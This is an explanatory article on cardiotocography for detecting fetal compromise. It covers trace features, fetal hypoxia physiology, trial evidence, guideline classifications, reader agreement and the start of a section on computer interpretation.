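# Computer and AI interpretation of cardiotocography for detecting fetal compromise

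## What the fetal heart trace records and what it is meant to detect

Cardiotocography (CTG) records a fetus's heart rate and the mother's contractions at the same time. Midwives and obstetricians use the resulting trace to look for fetal compromise, which means that the fetus is short of oxygen, or otherwise failing, badly enough to risk injury or death. Since the 1980s, engineers and clinicians have also written software to read traces, first with fixed rules and later with models fitted to the outcomes of past births.

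### The two curves

The mother usually wears two sensors on belts around her abdomen. One is a Doppler ultrasound transducer, which sends sound waves towards the fetal heart and picks up the echoes from its moving parts. The monitor estimates the heart rate from the interval at which the echo pattern repeats. The other sensor is a tocodynamometer, a strain gauge that registers the tightening of the abdominal wall when the uterus contracts. The monitor plots the heart rate, in beats per minute, above the uterine activity on the same time axis.

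Once the membranes have ruptured, staff can use internal sensors instead. An electrode clipped to the fetal scalp picks up the heart's electrical signal and times each beat directly. A catheter inside the uterus measures the pressure of each contraction. Both are more accurate than the belts, but they cost more and carry a risk of infection.

The external ultrasound sensor can lose the fetal heart signal when the mother or fetus moves, and the monitor can count each beat twice, miss every second beat, or pick up the mother's pulse instead. *Computerised Cardiotocography Analysis for the Automated Detection of Fetal Compromise during Labour* (Mendis, Palaniswami and colleagues, 2023) puts agreement between the ultrasound and scalp electrode readings during labour at 62 to 73%. The external contraction sensor shows how often contractions occur but does not reliably measure their strength. It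 can also miss contractions, and *Electrohysterography for Uterine Contractility Monitoring* (Bayramli, Valluru and Goyal, 2026) cites a detection rate as low as 54% of those confirmed by a catheter.

Readers describe the heart rate curve by four features, for which Ayres-de-Campos, Spong and Chandraharan (2015), in *FIGO consensus guidelines on intrapartum fetal monitoring*, give the definitions of the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics (FIGO):

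- The **baseline** is the average level of the flattest stretches, estimated over ten minutes. The normal range is 110 to 160 beats per minute.
- **Variability** is the fluctuation around that level. On paper it makes the line look like a jagged band, normally 5 to 25 beats wide within any one minute.
- **Accelerations** are humps of more than 15 beats above the baseline that last more than 15 seconds. Most coincide with fetal movement.
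- **Decelerations** are troughs of more than 15 beats below the baseline, also lasting more than 15 seconds.

Decelerations differ in shape, timing and length. Early decelerations are shallow and coincide with a contraction. Variable decelerations, the majority in labour, fall to their lowest point in under 30 seconds and recover just as quickly, which gives them a V shape. Late decelerations slope gently. They start more than 20 seconds after a contraction begins and end after it finishes, so a reader needs a usable contraction curve to recognise them. Any deceleration that lasts longer than three minutes is classed as prolonged.

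Paper speed affects how clinicians read a trace. Monitors in many countries run the paper at 1 centimetre per minute, but those in North America and Japan almost always run it at 3. A clinician used to the slower speed will underestimate the variability in a trace drawn at the faster one.

### From reduced oxygen to injury

A fetus gets all its oxygen through the placenta. Contractions are the most common disturbance to this supply during labour. They squeeze the mother's blood vessels inside the uterine muscle and may also compress the umbilical cord. Ayres-de-Campos and Arulkumaran (2024), in *FIGO Consensus Guidelines on Intrapartum Fetal Monitoring*, report that the fetus takes up to 90 seconds to recover after a contraction in spontaneous labour. Recovery averages 138 seconds when staff have given oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions. Five one-minute contractions in ten minutes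 leave only a minute between contractions, which may be less than the fetus needs.

When oxygen in the fetus's arterial blood falls, sensors in the carotid arteries trigger the peripheral chemoreflex. The vagus nerve slows the heart, and vessels in less essential parts of the body narrow so that the brain and heart keep their supply. The slowing appears on the trace as a deceleration. An adult short of oxygen usually has a faster heart instead, and *Labouring on decelerations* (Giussani, 2016) explains why using experiments that Daly and Scott performed on anaesthetised dogs in the early 1960s. They perfused the carotid sensors with blood low in oxygen. The dogs' hearts slowed when a ventilator held their breathing constant, but sped up when they could breathe harder, because signals from the stretching lungs overrode the reflex. A fetus cannot get more oxygen by breathing harder, so the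 slowing persists and saves oxygen.

Physiologists still dispute how many decelerations arise this way. Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues attribute early decelerations to pressure on the fetal head, and variable ones to a reflex triggered by the rise in blood pressure when the cord is compressed. Giussani agrees with a review by Lear and colleagues that attributes most rapid falls in heart rate during labour to the chemoreflex. On that view, many guidelines overstate how informative the exact shape of a deceleration is, and the clinician's main task is to spot when a fetus stops coping.

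A healthy fetus with a good placenta can cope with hours of such episodes, but harm becomes possible when the oxygen shortage is severe, prolonged or repeated too often. The tissues then run short of oxygen as well, and cells switch to anaerobic metabolism, which yields about a nineteenth of the energy and produces lactic acid. Bicarbonate, haemoglobin and proteins in the blood neutralise the acid until they are depleted. The base deficit, in millimoles per litre, measures how depleted they are. Carbon dioxide that the placenta fails to remove also acidifies the blood, but the carbon dioxide clears quickly once gas exchange resumes, and there is no evidence that it causes injury by itself. Lactic acid crosses the placenta very slowly. The review *Increased variability of fetal heart rate during labour* describes how, if the episodes continue, the heart pumps less blood, blood pressure falls,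 and the brain loses the blood flow that the reflex had protected.

Researchers cannot in practice measure oxygen in fetal tissue, so they rely on blood sampled from the umbilical artery just after birth. A low pH in that blood is called acidaemia. The pH scale is logarithmic, so a drop of 0.3 means twice the concentration of hydrogen ions. The number of cases depends heavily on the cut-off. *Predicting Intrapartum Acidemia* (Varisco, Steyde and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 7 to 9% of newborns fall below 7.20, 1 to 3% below 7.10, and 0.26 to 1.3% below 7.00. Most of the cases in a study that uses 7.20 as its cut-off are babies who will be fine. A low pH combined with a large base deficit is called metabolic acidosis. Ayres-de-Campos and Arulkumaran set the pH cut-off at 7.00, while many studies use 7.05. A pH below 7.00 with a base deficit of at least 12 mmol/L occurs in about 14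 births in 10,000.

The vast majority of babies born with metabolic acidosis recover quickly and completely. In a minority, oxygen shortage leads to hypoxic-ischaemic encephalopathy (HIE), disturbed brain function in the newborn. To diagnose HIE, doctors look for metabolic acidosis, low Apgar scores (a rating of the newborn's condition in the first minutes), swelling of the brain on early imaging, and signs such as limpness, seizures or coma within 48 hours. Nearly all babies with mild HIE avoid major lasting damage. Of those with moderate HIE, which involves seizures, 20 to 30% die or have major neurological damage, as do most of those with severe HIE, which involves coma. HIE can lead to cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement, but asphyxia at birth causes only 10 to 20% of cerebral palsy cases in developed countries.

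Fetal heart rate is therefore only an indirect sign of the injury that staff want to prevent. It reflects how the fetal nervous system reacts to many things besides oxygen. Deep sleep can last 50 minutes and reduces variability almost to the lower limit of normal. A fever in the mother raises the baseline. Sedating drugs, infection or an older brain injury can flatten the trace even when the fetus is currently getting enough oxygen. A normal trace is much stronger evidence of adequate oxygen than an abnormal trace is of a shortage, since Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues knew of no documented case of oxygen shortage with acidosis shortly after a normal trace.

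### Before labour and during it

An antepartum trace is recorded before labour begins, when the fetus has no regular contractions to react to and should show normal variability and accelerations. Doctors order it mostly after the 28th week, typically because growth has slowed or the mother has a condition such as pre-eclampsia. Often the danger is that the placenta has been supplying the fetus poorly for weeks. Staff use the trace to judge whether the fetus is well now and likely to stay well until the next recording, which may be days away. The alternative to waiting is delivery, which at 29 weeks carries the risks of prematurity.

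During labour (intrapartum), the same sensors record a fetus under repeated stress. *Approaches to Preventing Intrapartum Fetal Injury* treats contractions as a kind of test, because each one limits the oxygen supply and can reveal a weakness that doesn't show between them. A reassuring trace doesn't stay valid for long, and Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues advise staff to reassess it at least every 30 minutes. A heart rate that stays below 80 beats per minute for more than five minutes, with reduced variability, needs emergency action, though this can often be something less than delivery, such as stopping oxytocin or turning the mother on her side.

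Decelerations are common during labour, and most fetuses that have them are unharmed. A rule that works on traces recorded before labour therefore needs to be tested on traces recorded during labour before anyone uses it there.

### Measuring how well a test works

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 labours, 50 babies suffer a serious outcome and a test of the trace flags 2,030 labours.

| | Affected | Unaffected | Total |
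|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 1,990 | 2,030 |
| Passed | 10 | 7,960 | 7,970 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of affected babies that the test flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of unaffected babies that it passes, 7,960 of 9,950, also 80%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged babies who are affected, 40 of 2,030, or 2%. The negative predictive value is the share of passed babies who are unaffected, 99.9%, which is only slightly above the 99.5% of all babies who were unaffected.

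Predictive values depend on how common the outcome is. If this test were used in a group in which 5% of babies were affected, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its positive predictive value would rise from 2% to 17%.

Many models give a score instead of a yes or no, and users choose the threshold for flagging a trace. A lower threshold catches more affected babies but also flags more healthy ones. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random affected case scores higher than a random unaffected one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC does not reflect how rare the condition is, so the invented test has an AUC of 0.80 even though 49 of every 50 flags are false alarms.

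Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*, cite a 1996 study by Nelson and colleagues for a false-positive rate of 99.8% in predicting cerebral palsy. This means that 99.8% of the babies whose traces showed repeated late decelerations or reduced variability did not develop cerebral palsy, so the positive predictive value was 0.2%. It does not mean that the trace flagged 99.8% of healthy babies.

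Tabulating traces against outcomes cannot correct for the effect of intervention during labour. If staff respond to an alarming trace by delivering the baby in time, the cord blood may be normal, and the study will record a false alarm.

### How the method spread

Listening to the fetal heart at intervals became routine in many countries during the 19th century. Continuous recording was developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Edward Hon, at Yale, recorded the fetal heart's electrical signal. Varisco and colleagues credit Hon and Lee with one of the first systematic descriptions of the heart rate patterns that precede a bad outcome. In Montevideo, Roberto Caldeyro-Barcia measured pressure inside the uterus and related falls in heart rate to the timing of contractions. Konrad Hammacher, in Düsseldorf, developed a way to record from outside the abdomen, and in 1968 Hewlett-Packard began selling a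 monitor based on his work.

Hospitals bought cardiotocography (CTG) machines widely in the 1970s, before large trials had been done, expecting them to prevent deaths and brain injuries from lack of oxygen. By 2008 American hospitals were using CTG in about 85% of deliveries.

### What the randomised trials found

The trials compared continuous CTG with intermittent auscultation, in which a midwife or doctor listens to the fetal heart for short periods with a trumpet-shaped stethoscope or a hand-held Doppler device. Current guidelines recommend listening for at least a minute every 15 minutes in the first stage of labour and every 5 minutes in the second. Alfirevic and colleagues pooled twelve such trials in a systematic review published by Cochrane. A thirteenth trial compared continuous with intermittent CTG and found no clear difference. No trial had an unmonitored group.

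| Outcome | Listening, per 1,000 | Continuous CTG, per 1,000 | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death around birth | 3 | 3 | 0.86 (0.59–1.23) | Low |
| Newborn seizures | 3 | 1 | 0.50 (0.31–0.80) | Moderate |
| Cerebral palsy | 3 | 4 | 1.75 (0.84–3.63) | Low |
| Caesarean section | 36 | 59 | 1.63 (1.29–2.07) | Low |
| Birth by forceps or vacuum | 102 | 118 | 1.15 (1.01–1.33) | Low |

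Continuous CTG halved seizures and raised the number of caesareans by nearly two-thirds, but produced no clear change in deaths or cerebral palsy. Alfirevic and colleagues estimated that monitoring 667 women continuously would prevent one seizure and lead to 15 extra caesareans. Where 15% of women already have a caesarean, which is closer to modern practice, the number of extra caesareans rises to 61, provided that CTG still increases the rate by the same proportion.

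The two null results are weak evidence that CTG has no benefit. To show that CTG prevents one death in 1,000 births, a trial would need more than 50,000 women, and the pooled analysis of deaths included 33,513. The evidence on cerebral palsy is weaker still. Most of it comes from a 1985 trial in Dublin with almost 13,000 women, where the rate was 0.15% with listening and 0.18% with CTG. If birth asphyxia causes 15% of cases and CTG prevents half of those, the monitored group in a trial of that size would have had about nine affected children instead of ten. The apparent increase in the pooled figure comes from a Seattle trial that followed up 173 children born very prematurely, and Alfirevic and colleagues regard it as a possible chance finding. Only one trial reported HIE.

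CTG looks more effective when only deaths from oxygen shortage in labour are counted. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, the protocol for a later trial of computer alerts called INFANT, cites a meta-analysis in which continuous monitoring cut the odds of such deaths by 58%. However, the interval around that estimate ran from 2 to 83%, and the count depends on someone's judgement of what each baby died of.

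### Better reading or less monitoring

Supporters of CTG could point out that nearly all the trials dated from the 1970s to the early 1990s, when equipment and reading criteria were different. They could also blame the readers, who often disagree about the same trace. *Advancements in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (Lovers, Daumer and colleagues, 2025) notes that audits of deaths and brain injuries have repeatedly found failings in the use of CTG in cases that better care could have prevented. It proposes measuring the trace by computer and combining the results with clinical facts about mother and fetus.

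Sceptics attribute the same results to the signal itself. Most abnormal patterns predict acidaemia poorly, whoever reads them, and the extra operations carry risks for the mother. Alfirevic and colleagues doubted that newer equipment had made the old trials irrelevant, because by 2017 neither computer analysis nor other refinements had shown a substantial clinical benefit. They also found much the same increase in caesareans among low-risk and high-risk women, which fits poorly with the common advice to reserve continuous CTG for high-risk labours. In *Revisiting the Value of Admission Cardiotocography in Term Pregnancies*, Tome, Lovers and colleagues describe hospitals that do not follow even that advice and still routinely record a trace when low-risk women arrive in labour, although international guidelines recommend listening to the fetal heart instead.

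The two camps disagree about why monitoring fails to prevent some injuries. If the trace contains warning signs that inconsistent readers miss, software that reads every trace the same way should prevent injuries. But if the traces of injured and uninjured babies overlap too much, software will only raise the same false alarms more consistently. Even perfect interpretation would make little difference in a hospital that cannot deliver the baby quickly enough.

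## How clinicians read traces by eye and how far they agree

Whether better reading would prevent injuries depends partly on how well clinicians read traces now. A midwife or obstetrician judges each feature by eye, then uses a guideline to classify the trace by its combination of features and find the advice for that category. There are 13 to 17 such guidelines worldwide, according to *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals* (Lukhele, Mulaudzi and Gundo, 2025). The most widely used come from FIGO, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG).

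### From features to a category

Under the 2015 FIGO guidelines, a trace is normal if its baseline and variability are within their normal ranges and it has no repetitive decelerations (those that accompany more than half of the contractions). A trace is pathological if it has any one serious finding, such as a baseline below 100 bpm, variability under 5 bpm for more than 50 minutes, repetitive late decelerations for more than 30 minutes, or a single deceleration longer than five minutes. Every other trace is suspicious.

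NICE grades contractions, baseline, variability and decelerations separately as white, amber or red. One amber feature makes the trace suspicious, and two amber features or one red make it pathological. *IMproving the practice of intrapartum electronic fetal heart rate MOnitoring with cardiotocography* describes the same rule in the 2017 version, which used the labels "non-reassuring" and "abnormal" instead of colours. NICE tells staff not to apply these rules to traces recorded before labour.

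American hospitals use three numbered categories that date from a 2008 expert workshop. The current national guidance is ACOG's *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025). Category I resembles FIGO's normal category, except that any late or variable deceleration rules it out. A trace is Category III if it has no visible variability and also has recurrent late decelerations, recurrent variable decelerations or an abnormally slow baseline. A trace with a smooth, wave-like pattern, called sinusoidal, is also Category III. All other traces are Category II. According to *Intrapartum Fetal Monitoring*, staff should speed up delivery if immediate measures do not improve a Category III trace.

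Two invented traces show how far the schemes can diverge.

| Trace | FIGO | NICE | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline up from 120 to 145 in an hour, variability of 4 for the last 40 minutes, no decelerations | Suspicious | Pathological | Category II |
| One late deceleration, otherwise normal | Normal | Pathological | Category II |

FIGO and NICE classify the trace with the rising baseline differently. Under FIGO, a baseline of 145 is still normal. Variability is too low to be normal, but it has not been low for 50 minutes, so the trace is suspicious, and staff should correct any reversible cause and watch closely. Under NICE, a rise of 20 beats or more is an amber feature, and so is variability below 5 for 30 to 50 minutes. Two amber features make the trace pathological, and staff should consider delivering the baby sooner.

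*An attempt to improve recognition of fetal acidemia* (Fogelberg, Wagner Bjurström and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether those two ambers should count as much as they do. It compared the traces of 364 Swedish babies born with acidaemia with those of 728 healthy controls. A baseline rise of at least 20 beats was associated with 4.8 times the odds of acidaemia, or 2.8 times after excluding traces with a baseline above 160. Low variability lasting 30 to 50 minutes was not associated with acidaemia (odds ratio 1.1, 95% interval 0.55 to 2.1), which is unsurprising because a healthy fetus can sleep deeply for that long. The invented trace is therefore classed as pathological partly because of a finding that did not help to identify acidaemia in the Swedish data.

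The difference over late decelerations dates from November 2025, when NICE made every late deceleration a red feature, however short and whether or not it recurs. It did so because late decelerations are associated with oxygen shortage (NICE, *Update information*, 2022). A reader who calls a single dip "late" instead of "variable" can now change a trace's classification from normal to pathological.

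### Why so many traces fall in the middle

The middle category is large under FIGO and the US scheme because it includes every trace that fits neither of the other two. Varisco and colleagues report that up to 85% of traces in daily practice can fall in Category II, the US middle category, for which the 2008 workshop gave no clear advice on management. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (O’Sullivan, Considine and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in a public Czech database, where three experts labelled 275 traces suspect, 149 normal and 115 pathological.

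In the Swedish results, traces in FIGO's suspicious category were somewhat more common among healthy babies (56%) than acidaemic ones (42%), based on subtracting the pathological traces from all those that were not normal. The suspicious category therefore seems to give little information about whether a baby is acidaemic.

Attempts to subdivide the middle category have had mixed success. In 2007 Parer and Ikeda sorted 134 patterns into five colours, from green to red. Coletta and colleagues later compared that scheme with the US one on 24 babies with a pH below 7.00 and 24 controls. Orange or red patterns identified 79% of the acidaemic babies, while Category III identified only 12.5%. Neither flagged any controls, but one reviewer read all the traces. Clark and colleagues wrote a decision tree for Category II traces. It would have led to operative delivery for 55 of 120 babies with a base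 deficit above 12 mmol/L, compared with 36 under ordinary care. Clark and colleagues thought such rules would identify only about half of these babies, even under ideal conditions.

### How far readers agree

Percentage agreement flatters readers because some of it arises by chance. Most studies therefore report kappa (κ), which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

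A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Suppose two readers each put 80% of traces in the middle category and 10% in each of the other two. If they did so at random, they would agree on 66% of traces (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 73%, kappa is 0.07 divided by 0.34, or about 0.21. Researchers commonly call values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, and 0.61 to 0.80 good or substantial.

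Santo and colleagues found something similar when they asked 27 clinicians from Portugal, Boston and London to read 151 traces. Readers using the US categories agreed most often but had the lowest kappa. The table shows their results alongside those of other groups.

| Readers | Traces | Scheme | Agreement | Kappa | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 clinicians, three centres | 151 | FIGO | 64% | 0.37 | Lukhele and colleagues |
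| 27 clinicians, three centres | 151 | NICE | 55% | 0.33 | Lukhele and colleagues |
| 27 clinicians, three centres | 151 | US | 73% | 0.15 | Lukhele and colleagues |
| 3 doctors, Thailand | 715 | US three-tier | not given | 0.52 | Lukhele and colleagues |
| 3 doctors, Thailand | 715 | Five-tier | not given | 0.30 | Lukhele and colleagues |
| 2 experts, Norway | 845 | Admission traces | not given | 0.38 (weighted) | Lukhele and colleagues |

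The weighted kappa in the Norwegian study penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The Thai doctors agreed with each other less when they used five categories than when they used three.

Midwives read most of the traces in many European hospitals. Neri, Ramirez Zegarra and colleagues (2025) gave six midwives in Parma 100 traces and let them consult the guideline as they read (*Interobserver agreement among midwives in cardiotocography interpretation using the 2015 FIGO guidelines*). Kappa was 0.35 overall, 0.50 for normal traces and 0.25 for suspicious ones. It was only 0.20 for variability and 0.36 for late decelerations, which now determine a NICE category on their own. The three junior midwives agreed with each other far more than the three seniors did (0.55 against 0.18). Neri and colleagues suggest that juniors follow the written rules more closely, while seniors rely more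 on experience.

Clinicians often agree more on single features than on the category. Under FIGO, the clinicians in Santo's study reached a kappa of 0.63 for the baseline and 0.53 for decelerations, but 0.37 for the whole trace. In *Interobserver agreement*, six clinicians at two Lithuanian hospitals showed the same pattern when they read 84 traces from labours with meconium (the baby's first stool) in the amniotic fluid. A disagreement over any one feature can change the category.

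Clinicians also sometimes interpret the same trace differently when they read it again. Devane and Lalor asked 28 midwives to read three traces twice, two hours apart. The midwives changed their verdict on 18% of readings of the normal trace, 29% of the suspicious one and 11% of the pathological one. Three traces is a very small sample, and the midwives may have remembered them after only two hours. In *Clinician Identification of Birth Asphyxia Using Intrapartum Cardiotocography* (2020), Farquhar, Armstrong and colleagues had ten experienced New Zealand clinicians reread 30 traces after a year. Individual clinicians agreed with their own earlier opinions on 63% to 93% of the traces. All ten had completed a course in fetal monitoring within the two years before the study.

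### Agreement without accuracy

High agreement does not prove that readers are accurate, because two readers who call every trace normal will always agree but miss every affected baby. The Parma study measured only agreement, so it cannot show whether the juniors or the seniors were right more often.

In *Large-scale analysis of interobserver agreement and reliability in cardiotocography interpretation during labor*, Ben M’Barek, Ben M’Barek and colleagues (2024) invited clinicians to use an online tool with 100 traces, half of them from babies with a cord pH below 7.15. Each trace covered the last 45 minutes before birth, and readers also saw the baby's sex, weight and length of gestation. The 120 participants, most of them in France, made 2,950 predictions, of which 58% were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance. Neither profession nor years of experience made a clear difference.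 Nine Czech experts who had read the same traces earlier were right 56% of the time.

In that study, Ben M'Barek and colleagues compared the majority verdicts of the residents, the midwives and the obstetricians on each trace. Agreement was 82%, with a kappa of 0.63. Two individual clinicians would agree less often, because majority votes smooth out individual differences. Still, the three groups mostly agreed even though their members were often wrong.

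The errors clustered near the cut-off pH of 7.15. Readers correctly classified 80% of babies with a pH below 6.98, but only 44% of those between 7.05 and 7.13. Much of the poor score reflects the choice of cut-off, since babies just below 7.15 have usually come to little harm. The traces were also missing an average of 19% of the heart rate signal.

Farquhar and colleagues studied a more serious outcome, moderate or severe encephalopathy. They mixed 35 traces from affected babies with 105 from healthy babies, excluding labours in which a sudden event explained the injury. Ten readers saw each trace from two hours to one hour before birth, when there might still have been time to act. On average, they called 75% of the affected babies' traces abnormal (individual readers ranged from 63% to 91%) and 33% of the healthy babies' traces. They would have taken a fetal blood sample or delivered at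 once in only 41% of the affected cases, so they more often failed to act on an abnormal trace than failed to recognise one.

### How well the categories predict acidaemia

The Swedish case–control study is the most detailed recent comparison of guidelines. Fogelberg and colleagues defined cases as babies with a cord pH below 7.05, or below 7.10 after a caesarean in the first stage of labour. Controls had a pH of at least 7.15 and high Apgar scores. Two of the researchers read each trace, usually the last hour before birth, without knowing which group it came from, and a third settled disagreements. The team then built a new template from the patterns most strongly linked to acidaemia, which classes a trace as pathological if it meets any one criterion.

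The table below gives the sensitivity and specificity of the pathological category. The last three columns apply these figures to a hypothetical 10,000 labours in which 1% of babies have acidaemia.

| Template | Sensitivity | Specificity | Affected babies flagged (of 100) | Unaffected babies flagged (of 9,900) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIGO 2015 | 50.8% | 92.6% | 51 | 730 | 6.5% |
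| Swedish 2017 | 57.1% | 91.2% | 57 | 870 | 6.1% |
| NICE 2022 | 87.4% | 70.6% | 87 | 2,910 | 2.9% |
| New template | 86.3% | 77.9% | 86 | 2,190 | 3.8% |

In this example, using NICE instead of FIGO would detect 36 or 37 more affected babies, with about 60 extra false flags for each one. The true ratio is probably higher, because the study's controls were unusually healthy and excluded babies with a borderline pH. However, a flag does not have to lead to surgery, and staff can first ask a senior colleague to look at the trace.

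The new template finds about as many affected babies as NICE with a quarter fewer false flags. The criterion that contributed most to its sensitivity is whether the heart rate spends at least half of a 30-minute period below its baseline. This was true of 62% of the acidaemic babies and 11% of the controls, and it alone caught more cases than all of FIGO's pathological criteria together. The template's other criteria caught many of the same babies, so without this one sensitivity fell only to 79.4%, while specificity rose to 81.9%. Fogelberg and colleagues caution that the pattern is not typical of fetal distress before the second stage of labour, when the cervix is fully open and the mother pushes. They also built and tested the template on the same births, which tends to overstate a rule's accuracy. It needs a trial on new traces before any hospital adopts it.

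Kling and colleagues found a similar contrast between FIGO and NICE in an earlier study of 573 births, 38 of them with a pH below 7.10. NICE's pathological category had a sensitivity of 92%, and FIGO's had a specificity of 90%. Results vary widely between studies. For the same pH cut-off, Zamora del Pozo and colleagues reported sensitivities of 24% for FIGO, 39% for the 2017 NICE rules and 15% for Category III.

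A normal trace doesn't guarantee a normal pH. In Bruno and colleagues' study of 4,274 births, 13 of the 42 babies with a pH of 7.10 or below had Category I traces in the half hour before delivery. This seems to contradict the claim in the FIGO guidelines that no one has documented oxygen shortage with acidosis soon after a normal trace. The two can be reconciled if some of the 13 had a low pH mainly from carbon dioxide, which a pH reading alone can't distinguish from lactic acid.

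In routine practice, most babies delivered by caesarean for a worrying trace have a normal blood pH. Çetinkaya Demir and Orhaner (2026), in *Association of Intrapartum Cardiotocography Findings with Umbilical Arterial Blood Gas Parameters*, followed 596 women at a Turkish hospital, of whom 162 had a caesarean for suspected fetal compromise. Only 12 of those babies had a pH below 7.20, a positive predictive value of 7.4%. Another 16 babies had a pH that low but had not been suspected of compromise. These estimates are rough because they rest on 28 babies with a low pH. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been babies delivered before their pH fell.

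### Reading a trace after the outcome is known

Researchers who test guidelines normally hide the baby's outcome from the people reading the traces, but reviews of bad outcomes rarely do this. In *Low sensitivity of the new FIGO classification system for electronic fetal monitoring*, at least three people read each trace without knowing the outcome, which the researchers considered necessary to avoid bias.

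Farquhar and colleagues describe a direct test of the effect, in which 123 health professionals assessed 42 traces, first without knowing the outcome and then knowing it. They judged the traces more pessimistically once they knew the outcome. Readers change their minds on a second look anyway, but that alone should shift verdicts in both directions, not mainly towards pessimism. This single experiment doesn't show how often hindsight would change a verdict in a real inquiry.

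New Zealand's national committee on deaths and injuries around birth reviewed the cases of babies born in 2010 and 2011 who developed encephalopathy, and concluded that errors in reading traces and in acting on them were common. But the committee acknowledged that its review teams could not assess the traces fairly, because they knew what had happened to each baby.

O'Sullivan and colleagues report that obstetric cases made up 9% of clinical negligence claims in England in 2019/20 but half of the £2.3 billion paid out. NHS Resolution, which handles these claims, found in its reviews that errors in interpreting the heart rate were the most common theme. But an expert who examines a trace for a claim usually knows that the baby was injured, and so may sincerely see an obvious warning in a trace that a competent colleague would have judged acceptable at the time.

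The blind readings from New Zealand support the view that many traces recorded before brain injury look abnormal. But the same readers also called a third of healthy babies' traces abnormal, and their readiness to act in the affected cases ranged from 23% to 57%. One expert's testimony that any competent clinician would have intervened is therefore weak evidence. A fairer review would mix the disputed trace with traces from healthy babies, give them all to several readers who know only what the staff knew at the time, and report how many would have acted on the disputed trace. An inquiry would still need to ask whether earlier delivery could have prevented the injury.

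### Context, physiology and training

Critics conclude from such results that visual reading is too unreliable to serve as a standard. Neri and colleagues say this of the FIGO rules, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard for judging whether a reading is correct. Software trained on expert labels has the same problem.

Defenders answer that these studies test an artificial task, because staff on a labour ward read a trace knowing whether the mother has a fever, whether there is meconium, how well the baby has grown and how close birth is. A trace that is tolerable ten minutes before birth may be unacceptable with hours of labour to go. NICE's *Recommendations that have been deleted or changed without an evidence review* tells staff to consider maternal, fetal and labour factors along with the trace, and to consider intervening sooner when there are risk factors.

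Kelly, Redmond and colleagues (2021), in *Training in the use of intrapartum electronic fetal monitoring with cardiotocography*, note that poor growth, maternal fever, contraction activity and meconium each help to predict a poor outcome for the baby. Clinicians may not use such context consistently, though. Farquhar's readers had a short history with each trace, including the state of the amniotic fluid, oxytocin use, the mother's temperature and the progress of labour, yet kappa between pairs of readers on whether to act immediately ranged from only 0.08 to 0.51. Missing context can't explain their disagreement, although it may explain part of the disagreement in other studies.

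Some defenders also want to change what readers look for. In physiology-based interpretation, which international experts set out in 2018 and revised in 2024, readers start with the type of hypoxia (oxygen shortage) and how well the fetus is compensating. Milton Keynes University Hospital's *Fetal monitoring guideline* has separate flow charts for no evidence of hypoxia and for gradually evolving, subacute and acute hypoxia. In the gradual form, decelerations come first, accelerations disappear and the baseline then rises as the fetus releases stress hormones. In the subacute form, the fetus spends more time in decelerations than at its baseline, which is close to the measure that did so well in Sweden. Acute hypoxia appears as a single long deceleration. Zamora del Pozo and colleagues found that a physiology-based guideline detected 79% of babies with a pH below 7.10, far more than FIGO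 or NICE did in the same study. But a guideline can reach a higher sensitivity simply by flagging more traces, so this result alone doesn't show that the physiology-based one is better.

Andres, Schäffler and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological cardiotocography interpretation and neonatal morbidity*, report what happened when a whole hospital in Ulm, Germany, adopted the approach. Staff had an eight-hour course in late 2019, followed by 15 months of weekly case discussions, and began documenting traces in the new way in May 2022. The researchers compared 2,352 births in 2018 with 2,132 in the year after full adoption:

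| Outcome | 2018 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Cord pH below 7.10 | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Cord pH below 7.00 | 0.55% | 0.42% |
| Transfer to the neonatal unit | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| Drugs to relax the uterus | 16.9% | 35.6% |
| Caesarean section | 10.2% | 13.3% |

The falls in mild acidaemia and in transfers are encouraging, though there were too few babies with a pH below 7.00 to show a difference. A comparison of two periods four years apart can't isolate the effect of a reading method. In the hospital's figures for all births, transfers had already fallen from 22.7% in 2018 to 16.9% in 2021 and did not fall further after the new documentation began. The earlier training might explain that fall, but so might other changes in care.

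Andres and colleagues also report no increase in caesareans after statistical adjustment. Among other factors, they adjusted for the use of drugs to relax the uterus, which had doubled as part of the new approach. Adjusting for something the programme itself changed can hide part of its effect, so the unadjusted rise also matters. Two of the researchers teach courses in the method.

Kelly and colleagues found 64 studies of training in general, including 13 randomised trials, but the evidence was weak. Five trials compared training with no training, and trained staff scored better on knowledge tests in all five. Four other studies reported better agreement between readers after training, although only one gave statistical evidence. Low Apgar scores became less common in two studies and did not clearly change in two others, and results for HIE were also inconsistent. No randomised trial measured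 outcomes for mothers or babies.

More intensive teaching improves agreement on some features more than others. In a Swedish study that Lukhele and colleagues summarise, six obstetricians read 106 traces. Those who had taken an online course and extended on-site training agreed better about variability than those who had taken only the online course (kappa 0.53 against 0.41), but agreement about decelerations was about the same in both groups (0.42 against 0.44).

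So far, the defence is stronger on what readers should consider than on whether teaching them to consider it protects babies. Training can raise test scores and probably makes some judgements more consistent. To show that it prevents injuries, researchers would need to randomise hospitals to different training programmes and track the babies' outcomes and the number of operations.

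## How software turns a heart rate signal into an alert

A rule-based program produces the same result every time it is given the same data, which no group of human readers does, but it can be consistently wrong. Programs read a trace in a series of steps, and an error at one step usually carries over into the next.

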